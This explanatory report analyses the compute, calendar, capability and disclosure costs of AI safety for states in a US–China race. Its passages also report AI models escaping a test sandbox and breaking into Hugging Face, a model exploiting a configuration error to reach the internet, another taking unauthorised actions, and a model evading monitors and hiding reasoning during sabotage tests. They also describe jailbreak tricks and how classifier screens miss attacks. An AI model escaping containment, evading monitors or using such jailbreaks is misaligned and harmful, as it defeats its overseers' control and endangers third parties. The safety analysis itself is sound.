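# Compute, Calendar Time, Capability and Disclosure: Four Costs of AI Safety for States in a Race

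## What counts as a cost of AI safety, and why separate four kinds?

A safety cost is anything a developer or a state gives up to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer. Researchers also call it a safety tax or an alignment tax, where alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A developer may give up computing power, time, performance or secrecy. These costs matter most under competition, because a developer that accepts them may fall behind one that does not. The main case in 2026 is the rivalry between the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

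On the EA Forum, a discussion site, the standard definition of an alignment tax is the extra cost of building aligned AI rather than unaligned AI. The cost is therefore a difference between two systems, only one of which is built. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees two ways to deal with it. One is to get developers to bear the cost, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it by working on algorithms that are easier to align.

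Any estimate of the cost of safety depends on which unbuilt system is used for comparison. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to the raw model GPT-3. They did so even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion and a few worked examples to follow. Measured against the raw model, alignment training had a negative cost in performance. But a developer with no interest in safety would also train its model to follow instructions, since customers want that. The fairer baseline is the product that such a developer would have sold, which leaves refusals, filters and extra tests as the cost of safety. Leike noted that the ratings did not account for content restrictions.

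Developers consider accepting the costs of safety because training does not reliably produce the behaviour they want. A model learns from examples rather than hand-written rules, so its makers cannot predict its behaviour by reading the code, and it may be misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims nobody intended. Tests catch only some of these problems, and a system may pass them and misbehave afterwards. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

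Four kinds of safety cost should be counted separately. Compute cost is the extra computing power that safety work uses in training, testing or running a system. Calendar cost is how long safety work delays training, internal use or release. Capability cost is the performance or permitted uses that a safety measure removes. Disclosure cost is the harm to a state from what a safety measure reveals to people outside the project. Wages and fees are also safety costs, but money is probably what a state in a race can supply most easily.

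Economists often combine these costs into one budget. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, competing actors split their spending between safety, which sets the probability of a disaster, and performance, which sets how well they compete. The model describes a real tradeoff in compute, since a chip running a safety test cannot train a stronger model at the same time. It fits the other costs less well. More chips may not shorten a test that has to run for a set time, and no amount of spending can make disclosed information secret again.

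### Where in development the costs arise

Building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six overlapping stages, and safety work can add to the cost of each.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, and may remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. This filtering takes labour and some computing power, and it can leave the model without knowledge that a customer or ministry would have wanted it to have. The next step is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a safety measure that forces a developer to repeat part of it requires more compute and more calendar time.

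Post-training, the later and shorter stages that shape how a pretrained model behaves, needs less compute than pretraining but a great deal of labour. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and each failed test can mean another round. Next they combine the model with other software into a usable system, and they may add a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. The filter runs whenever someone uses the system, so its compute cost is ongoing, and it also has a capability cost if it blocks legitimate requests.

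A developer can deploy a model internally, within the company, or externally, to customers and the public. The difference matters in a race because delaying public release reduces sales, whereas delaying internal use also deprives the developer of any help the model would have given its research. A government might care more about internal use than about the release date, because it can use a model that the public never sees. Outsiders also know least about systems in internal use, so inspections at that stage can reveal the most. Monitoring and updates continue after release for as long as the system is in service.

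### Two earlier classifications

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished three ways a system can compete with its rivals. It is performance-competitive to the extent that its ability to perform the relevant tasks compares with theirs, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it sooner than its rivals, or not much later. He had searched an alignment forum for the word "competitive" and found that people usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

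Kokotajlo's examples show why the distinction is worth keeping. He judged value learning, which means training the most advanced AI systems to have human values, to be very performance-competitive and fairly cost-competitive, but weak on date because it is slow to get right. He judged iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems to imitate humans and then scales them up, to be decent on date but weaker on cost and performance. He called these judgements "hot takes", and they are weak evidence about the two proposals. He argued that the most important kind of competitiveness depends on the kind of race.

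Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, compared an aligned system with its unaligned counterpart and distinguished three taxes. Alignment imposes a performance tax if it makes the model perform worse on some capability than the unaligned version would. A development tax is the effort or expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

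Leike also proposed a way to convert lost performance into compute. If the aligned model needs T per cent more compute at the time of use to raise its performance from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T per cent. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike gave a figure of 40 per cent for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the figure is 30 per cent if only the additional answers count, as in his first example.

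| Kind of cost | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Part of cost-competitiveness | Part of the development tax; also his unit for pricing lost performance |
| Calendar time | Date-competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Capability | Performance-competitiveness | Performance tax |
| Disclosure | No category | No category |

The match is inexact in places. Leike's and Kokotajlo's categories for expense both cover more than compute. Leike counts time only once a pretrained model exists, so he would not count a delay that a safety measure caused in pretraining itself. The two baselines can also give different results. A developer with a long lead (the number of months by which its best model precedes a comparable model of its rival) can face a heavy tax in Leike's sense and still be competitive in Kokotajlo's.

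Neither list includes disclosure. If an inspection leaks a training method and a rival uses it to catch up, the inspected system is still as fast, cheap and capable as before, so Leike's comparison shows no loss. Kokotajlo's would show one indirectly, because the rival has improved, but it would not identify the leak as the cause. It would also miss harm unrelated to the rival's models, such as a foreign intelligence service learning where a data centre is vulnerable.

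### Why disclosure weighs more on a state than on a firm

Leike was writing about a commercial market, where he argued that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or less restricted product. He pointed to DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safeguards, and to rivals with fewer safeguards that were more widely adopted, though he conceded that the products also differed in other ways. Customers care about price, quality and availability, not about what an outside tester learned about the model. This may be why he did not discuss disclosure.

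The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that firms sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect their secrets. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that relates evaluators' access to risk. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude that firms can likely contain this risk with safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and interfaces through which outsiders can study a model while its parameters stay on the company's servers. Independent testing can also benefit a firm by raising the confidence of customers and regulators.

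For the inspected state, the main cost of monitoring is the information it reveals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models one state that may arm and another that may monitor it. Monitoring shows whether the first state is keeping its promise, but it may also show how to attack that state more effectively or how strong its other forces are. The monitoring state cannot bind itself to ignore what it learns, and the inspected state cannot enforce a non-disclosure agreement in court. The model leaves out the budget for inspectors, which the paper describes as typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict.

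Coe and Vaynman wrote about weapons, and their argument applies to AI only to the extent that checking a safety promise also exposes something a rival could use. A test by a state's own agency reveals much less to the rival than an inspection by an international team, even if both run the same experiments.

### How each cost changes as systems grow more capable

None of the four costs is a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats the required spending on safety as a function of capability. For a technology at capability level C, let S(C) be the level of safety that averts the danger. If we measure both by the dollars or researcher-months that go into them, the safety tax at that level is S(C)/C. A tax of 10 per cent means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability.

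For some problems, S stops rising once engineers find a solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, can be used in ever larger buildings. In computer security, S keeps rising because every advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Many technologies mix the two patterns. Cotton-Barratt expects S to start low for a typical technology, because a weak technology can do little damage. He expects it to peak while researchers are still working out how to make the technology safe, then settle at the level that routine precautions require.

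The height of the peak matters most to him. Developers should have a fairly easy time if the tax never exceeds 0.1 per cent, but they will need very serious coordination if safety requires a thousand times the investment in capability. A sudden peak is harder to cope with than a gradual one. Since safety is a matter of degree, he also draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people are willing to tolerate. These curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be true of AI.

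*AI safety tax dynamics*, a second essay by Cotton-Barratt (2024), places the peak safety tax for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems have somewhat outgrown human ability. He argues that systems before that point have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and that much of the theory of alignment should be in place after it. The required tax rises if AI automates capability research sooner than safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. He is "not super confident" in this picture, which relies partly on very advanced systems having some philosophical competence. Will Aldred, replying to the essay, put the chance that superintelligence would have such competence by default at 30 or 40 per cent, though the two meant somewhat different things by the term.

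Cotton-Barratt's single curve does not show the differences among the four costs, though he grants that time spent in sequence may matter separately from total effort. Leike's figures suggest how calendar cost can fall and then rise. OpenAI's alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three by 2022, because his team could reuse data and code. He warned that this saving would not last, because developers will need time to build new methods once models do work that people struggle to check. He also guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, and that most of this expense did not depend on the model's size. The percentage would therefore have been smaller for a larger model, as long as the same method worked.

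Safety testing is likely to require more disclosure as models become more capable. Charnock and colleagues suggest that being able to query a model may be enough to test a minor update. They propose partial access to the model's internals for a significant jump in capability. For a step-change, they propose full access and detailed information about training data and safeguards. Under this scheme, testers would need the most access to the models a state most wants to keep secret.

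### One outside test on four scales

If a government required six weeks of outside testing before a frontier model went on sale, that would be long by current standards. Six weeks is 30 business days, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 for most evaluations. Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before release was more than two weeks and at most three. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked by its compiler, gives three working days for the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Opus 4.6 and three weeks for the evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an independent testing organisation. Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary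 experiments to take significant time.

The six weeks of testing probably use little compute compared with pretraining, which occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Testers need some chips to query the model, and more if they repeat experiments or retrain copies of it.

The calendar cost is between zero and six weeks. It is six weeks if the developer finishes the model, hands it to the outsiders and waits. It is close to zero if the outsiders work on an early version while the developer completes its own tests, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model on sale may then differ too much from the one they examined. Either way, the developer's staff have to supervise the outsiders' access.

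Testing does not itself make a model less capable. It has a capability cost only if the results lead the developer to add a filter or withdraw a use. A long test may even reduce that cost, because evaluators with time to repeat their experiments are less likely to report a danger that does not exist.

The disclosure cost depends on how much access evaluators have. Evaluators who can only query the model still learn what it can do, and a government might regard the model's cyberattack skills as secret. If they also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they may be able to infer its size and details of its architecture. Full access to its internals could let them recover some of its parameters. Evaluators who serve several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how between them. A shorter test would not reduce this exposure much, because an evaluator could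 learn a good deal of the sensitive information in the first week.

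## How much computing power does safety use?

Safety work uses computing power to train a model to behave as intended, to test it, to check it while it is running, and to research better methods. Training and testing use computing power once per version of a model, however many people later use it. The computing power needed to check a running model grows with the number of requests. Safety research needs no set amount, because the developer decides how much to do.

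OpenAI's computing capacity shows how many chips these percentages can represent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. OpenAI split this capacity roughly evenly between research and serving users. One per cent of the serving half is equivalent to about 8,500 H100s, and 20 per cent to about 170,000, which is more than the company's total capacity in 2023.

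### Training and testing

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a guess, now out of date, of 5 to 20 per cent for InstructGPT's alignment tax. The guess also covered researchers' effort, code and payments to human labellers, so the compute alone must have cost less.

Developers seldom publish an equivalent figure for current models, and it would be hard to calculate. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the alignment work on GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, ran from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error. When safety is part of every stage, there is no separate block of compute to measure. Some of these changes may need no extra compute, since grading an answer by a strict standard can take as much compute as grading it by a lax one.

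OpenAI tested Astra by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. That is a tiny amount of use for a company with around a billion users. Testing takes more compute when a developer tests more versions or uses longer tasks, so agents that work for hours need a lot of compute to test.

Investigating accidents also takes computing power. In July 2026, several models escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to build.

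### Checks on a running model

Anthropic has greatly reduced the computing power its safeguards need. It guards its Claude models with classifiers, which are smaller models that label text as harmful or harmless. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In the first version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent and added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculated the added compute by counting the text each classifier would have to read in 1,000 real exchanges. If traffic doubles, the number of chips needed doubles, but the percentage of added compute stays the same.

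Attackers learned to disguise harmful answers so that they looked harmless when read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had a single classifier read the question and answer together. Attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the first version.

The team next added a screening classifier that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the main one and passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10 per cent of traffic. Together with other optimisations, this reduced compute to 28 per cent of the first version's. The screening classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining compute because it had to process every exchange.

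The last step was to replace the lower-compute classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on internal signals that Claude already produces as it writes. For a version of Gemma 3, a Google model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model. The final system uses 3.5 per cent as much compute as the first version and withstood attack better than any earlier version. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1 per cent for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. But the system was built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less compute to run, so the same classifier probably adds a larger percentage there.

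OpenAI reports higher figures. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a safety model that reasons through a written policy before it judges content. In some launches this reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of total compute, or 19 per cent on top of the compute used for everything else. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and heavy checking and adjusts them as it learns where the risks are, so the overhead may fall later.

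In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a new system that monitors its models for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI estimated that the system adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools. For Astra it covers all tool use, and in September OpenAI extended it to customers' use. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

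The gap between 1 and 20 per cent probably has more to do with the two tasks than with the companies' skill. Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject. OpenAI's monitor checks whether a model oversteps its instructions, which can happen in any job, and it reads all of the model's actions and written reasoning.

None of these overheads includes the compute used to make up for lost performance, which Leike measures. The two kinds of overhead can multiply. A model that must always produce two answers has a tax of 100 per cent by his measure. If a monitor with a 20 per cent overhead reads both answers, the developer needs 2.4 times the original compute, a tax of 140 per cent.

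### Safety research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public should be able to see how laboratories divide their compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's estimate for one week, and it excludes the compute used to serve customers. If Anthropic splits its compute between research and development and serving customers about as evenly as OpenAI did in 2025, safety work takes about 3 per cent of the total.

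Safety research makes up so small a share of development costs that a developer can tolerate it being very inefficient. Leike imagined AI systems doing alignment research that would normally take 1 per cent of the cost of developing a new model. Even a 1,000 per cent tax on those systems would raise that share to only 11 per cent. He added that the costs would compound if each new generation of models carried a much heavier tax than the last.

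Recent proposals would give safety far more than 6 per cent of compute. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes giving safety a quarter of compute once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model across many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The figure of a quarter is based on a loose analogy with nuclear power, where safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a company cutting capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. Serving customers takes 51 per cent, which leaves 29 per cent for safety and everything else.

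The effect of giving safety research more compute depends on where that compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models.

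In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Also taking compute from capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. The starting risks are assumptions, so the comparison between taking compute from customers and from capability research is more useful than the probabilities. A state in a race would probably prefer to take compute from customers, because that would not delay its best model.

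### Can a developer keep expensive checks for the riskiest tasks?

Very heavy checks would use a manageable amount of compute if a developer could confine them to the few tasks that might lead to catastrophe. For those tasks, it might have several models check one another's work, or use a slower model that specialists have vetted thoroughly. If the tasks take up a share f of all compute and these measures multiply the compute they need by k, total compute rises by a fraction f × (k − 1).

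| Share of compute that gets the treatment | Overhead if it costs 10 times as much | Overhead if it costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 5% | 45% | 495% |
| 12% | 108% | 1,188% |

At 0.1 per cent, even using a hundred times the compute adds only about half as much to the total as OpenAI's monitoring does. At 1 per cent, it doubles the total, so a policy described as "under 1 per cent" could add little compute or nearly double it.

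False alarms increase the share of tasks that receive the compute-intensive treatment. If 0.1 per cent of tasks are dangerous, a screen that catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of harmless tasks will send about 5.1 per cent of all tasks for that treatment. If the treatment uses a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary task, the overhead is about 500 per cent, nearly all of it used on harmless tasks.

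Anthropic's real figures are similar. Its probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system refused 0.05 per cent, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe flagged. Anthropic can tolerate so many false alarms because its second check is also a small model. A developer could filter traffic in stages like this and then apply a treatment that uses a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary exchange to the last 0.05 per cent, for an overhead of about 5 per cent.

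Missed tasks are a worse problem than false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews the laboratories' filters, notes that the strong classifier receives only the traffic that the low-compute screen flags, so adding compute to the second stage does not help catch tasks the screen misses. Attackers have split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told a model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings".

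Anthropic's latest system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, which is good evidence that a screen can recognise one well-defined kind of danger. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the company's bounty programme found general-purpose jailbreaks for the system's two-stage predecessor. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, and a hostile intelligence service would be able to supply both.

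Misaligned behaviour is harder to screen for because it can occur in tasks on any subject. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra respected safety limits better than Sol. Still, OpenAI monitors every task in which Astra uses tools, so the company does not appear to rely on a screen to pick out dangerous tasks.

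A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance where risky work takes place. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of hacking skills, which could be recognised as risky without a classifier. However, risky work may be a large part of what a laboratory does. AI-driven research, in which AI systems help build their successors, is an obvious candidate for extra care, and it took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute in that same week of July. Doubling the compute used for this work would add 12 per cent to the research and development total. The figure of under 1 per cent is therefore plausible for safeguards against misuse by customers but much less so for safeguards on AI development itself.

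### When dearer compute makes a race safer

The price of compute can also change how safe competitors choose to be. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out in full the model in which rivals divide their spending between safety and performance. Each player buys compute and uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

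Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the player avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. The constants A and B measure how productive the player is. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A player's chance of winning is its share of all players' total performance, and a disaster hurts every player.

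When the players are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that multiplying both amounts of compute by c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5 and a fall in price leads everyone to double both amounts. If θ = 2, the odds of safety fall by 29 per cent, because the gain in performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ = 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent, so a higher price would make the race more dangerous.

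This result is about the level of safety that players achieve, which can differ from how much they spend on it. When compute becomes more expensive, developers may buy less of it for safety and still be safer, because their systems are weaker. The value of θ is unknown, and the evidence from how much compute safeguards use is mixed. Anthropic's filters came to need less compute while Claude improved, which fits a low θ, but OpenAI widened its monitoring when it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking skills, which fits a high θ.

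Governments rarely change the price equally for everyone, since subsidies and export controls favour one side. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one player can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured player can be careful without losing. This result assumes a fixed prize, but a state that values stronger AI for its own sake might use the subsidy to go faster.

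Smaller subsidies can do harm. Helping a player that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them. In the model, players also know each other's abilities, choose only once and cannot leave the race, so it is a rough guide to a years-long contest between states.

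### Why a chip-poor state feels the cost more

A 20 per cent overhead leaves any developer with five-sixths of its compute for other work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, with β = 0.5, this lowers performance by about 9 per cent whether the developer has a million chips or ten thousand. In this model, a proportional overhead is therefore no greater burden for a state with few chips.

A given set of tests or research experiments needs the same number of chips whoever runs it, so it takes a larger share of compute from a state that has less. According to a second-hand summary by CalcSnippets, Anthropic has cited estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, may produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A safety programme that needed 2 per cent of Nvidia's output would take half of Huawei's. The estimate is weak evidence of how much compute China has, since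 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and those developers also use foreign chips. But even if China had five times as much as the estimate implies, the same programme would take a tenth of it.

A state with many chips can also replace the computing power it uses for safety. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a well-funded American laboratory can rent more from a large pool. A developer that cannot get more chips has to take chips for safety work from training, research or customers.

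A state with few chips can avoid some of the fixed compute that safety research requires by using methods others have released. Anthropic has published its probe method, and anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models and use them to check content. But the state still has to run the checks on its own chips, which it could otherwise use to help train its next model.

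## How much calendar time does safety take, and can money shorten it?

More chips can make up for the compute that safety work uses, but they save time on only some steps. A developer with twice as many chips can run thousands of simulated test tasks in half the time. It still cannot test the final version of a model until that version exists. How long safety takes therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as the amount of work in each.

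### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and it sets the earliest date a project can finish. A step outside that chain has slack, so it can run somewhat late without delaying anything else. Safety work with enough slack adds no calendar time, however many people or chips it needs.

Much safety work can run alongside development. During pretraining, staff can write the rules the model should follow, design tests and collect examples for training filters. Outside testers can examine early versions. Other steps have to wait for the model. Alignment training usually starts from a pretrained model, and if a test of the finished model reveals a fault, the developer has to fix it and test again.

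A company needs security in place before it starts training a model, because the model's weights (its parameters) become worth stealing well before the model is finished, and the company cannot take back a stolen copy. If its defences are not ready, it must either postpone training or accept the risk of theft.

Suppose a developer has just finished pretraining and plans the following steps. The durations are invented.

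| Step | Earliest start | Weeks | Weeks with twice the staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | At once | 4 | 2 |
| Building a misuse filter | At once | 3 | 1.5 |
| Internal tests on long tasks | After training and filter | 2 | 2 |
| Outside evaluation | After internal tests | 3 | 3 |
| Repairs and final check | After outside evaluation | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 8 |

Doubling staff and compute halves the time for alignment training but cuts the total by only a fifth. The filter also takes half as long, but this does not shorten the total because the filter was not on the critical path. The internal tests still take two weeks because the developer wants to watch the model work for that long, and a contract sets the length of the outside evaluation. Repairs still take a week because only a few engineers know the faulty part. Unlimited resources could not bring the total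 below six weeks.

Changing the order of the tests can save as much time as doubling the budget. If the outside evaluation runs at the same time as the internal tests, the original plan takes eight weeks with no extra staff or chips. But outsiders then receive a model that the company has not yet checked.

### OpenAI's pipeline from GPT-3 to 2022

Early alignment work at OpenAI shows how such a chain can become shorter. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, listed seven steps that developers took in sequence:

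1. collecting prompts
2. collecting human demonstrations of good answers
3. training the model on those demonstrations
4. collecting human comparisons between answers
5. training a second model to predict which answers people prefer
6. using that second model to guide reinforcement learning
7. having people evaluate the result

Most of these steps needed some repetition and debugging. Money helped cut the whole process from nine months to three, but much of that money had been spent on data and code that OpenAI could reuse. Extra spending late in the original nine months would probably have saved less time. For instance, more labellers could have compared answers faster, but the later steps would still have had to wait for their comparisons.

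Leike thought a large loss of performance for the sake of safety would be tolerable in AI systems that do alignment research, but that delay would still matter. If alignment research fell behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he called a very difficult coordination problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work without waiting for an agreement among developers.

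### Delays to training in 2026

A developer can delay training, internal use or release. Delaying training usually delays internal use and release too, but a company that delays only release may still be able to use the model itself. News reports often call any of these delays a "pause".

OpenAI's first pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended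 monitoring.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The two-week figure is a poor measure of how far OpenAI's models fell behind schedule. It may overstate the delay, since smaller-scale training and other research continued, as Fortune reported. It may also understate the delay, because a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting on 18 August to move to more secure environments. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards but did not say how many days it had lost.

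In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

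Compute probably helped keep this pause short. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. A developer can run many such agents at once, but engineers still have to fix the flaws they find and check that the fixes work, so more agents would shorten only part of the job.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents. In one of them, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

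Anthropic next delayed a model at the start of its development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

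Lack of money does not explain this delay, because Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before the announcement. According to Scripps News, it used the extra time to set up computing systems that protect weights better, and moved technical staff from other projects. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. A company can divide that many issues among many people, but new recruits would first have to learn its systems, so experienced staff were probably scarcer than money.

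A six-week delay to pretraining may delay release by less than six weeks, because staff can use the wait to prepare tests and filters that would otherwise have held up the model later. They cannot make up time this way if they spend the whole wait on security.

### Delays to internal use and release

Besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI's September pause covered both training and internal use. In August, OpenAI reduced the harm to safety research by moving safety and alignment work to its secure environments first, so that this work could restart before other research.

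Anthropic's four-month delay in making Mythos generally available may be the longest delay to a release in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) relates Amodei's account of it. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said the company had probably given up much of its lead of several months.

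That loss was largely commercial, since Anthropic had the models throughout. A four-month delay to training would matter more to a government, because nobody would have the model in the meantime.

OpenAI delayed the release of Astra for a similar reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. By 1 September OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The company had not announced an original release date, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay's length.

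In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Tech Trenches, a technology blog critical of the company, pointed out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Customers therefore already had recent models, and the pause delayed only sales of newer ones.

### Amodei's proposals for slowing the whole industry

Amodei has asked for much longer delays than Anthropic has adopted on its own. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a large group of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers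 across the internet.

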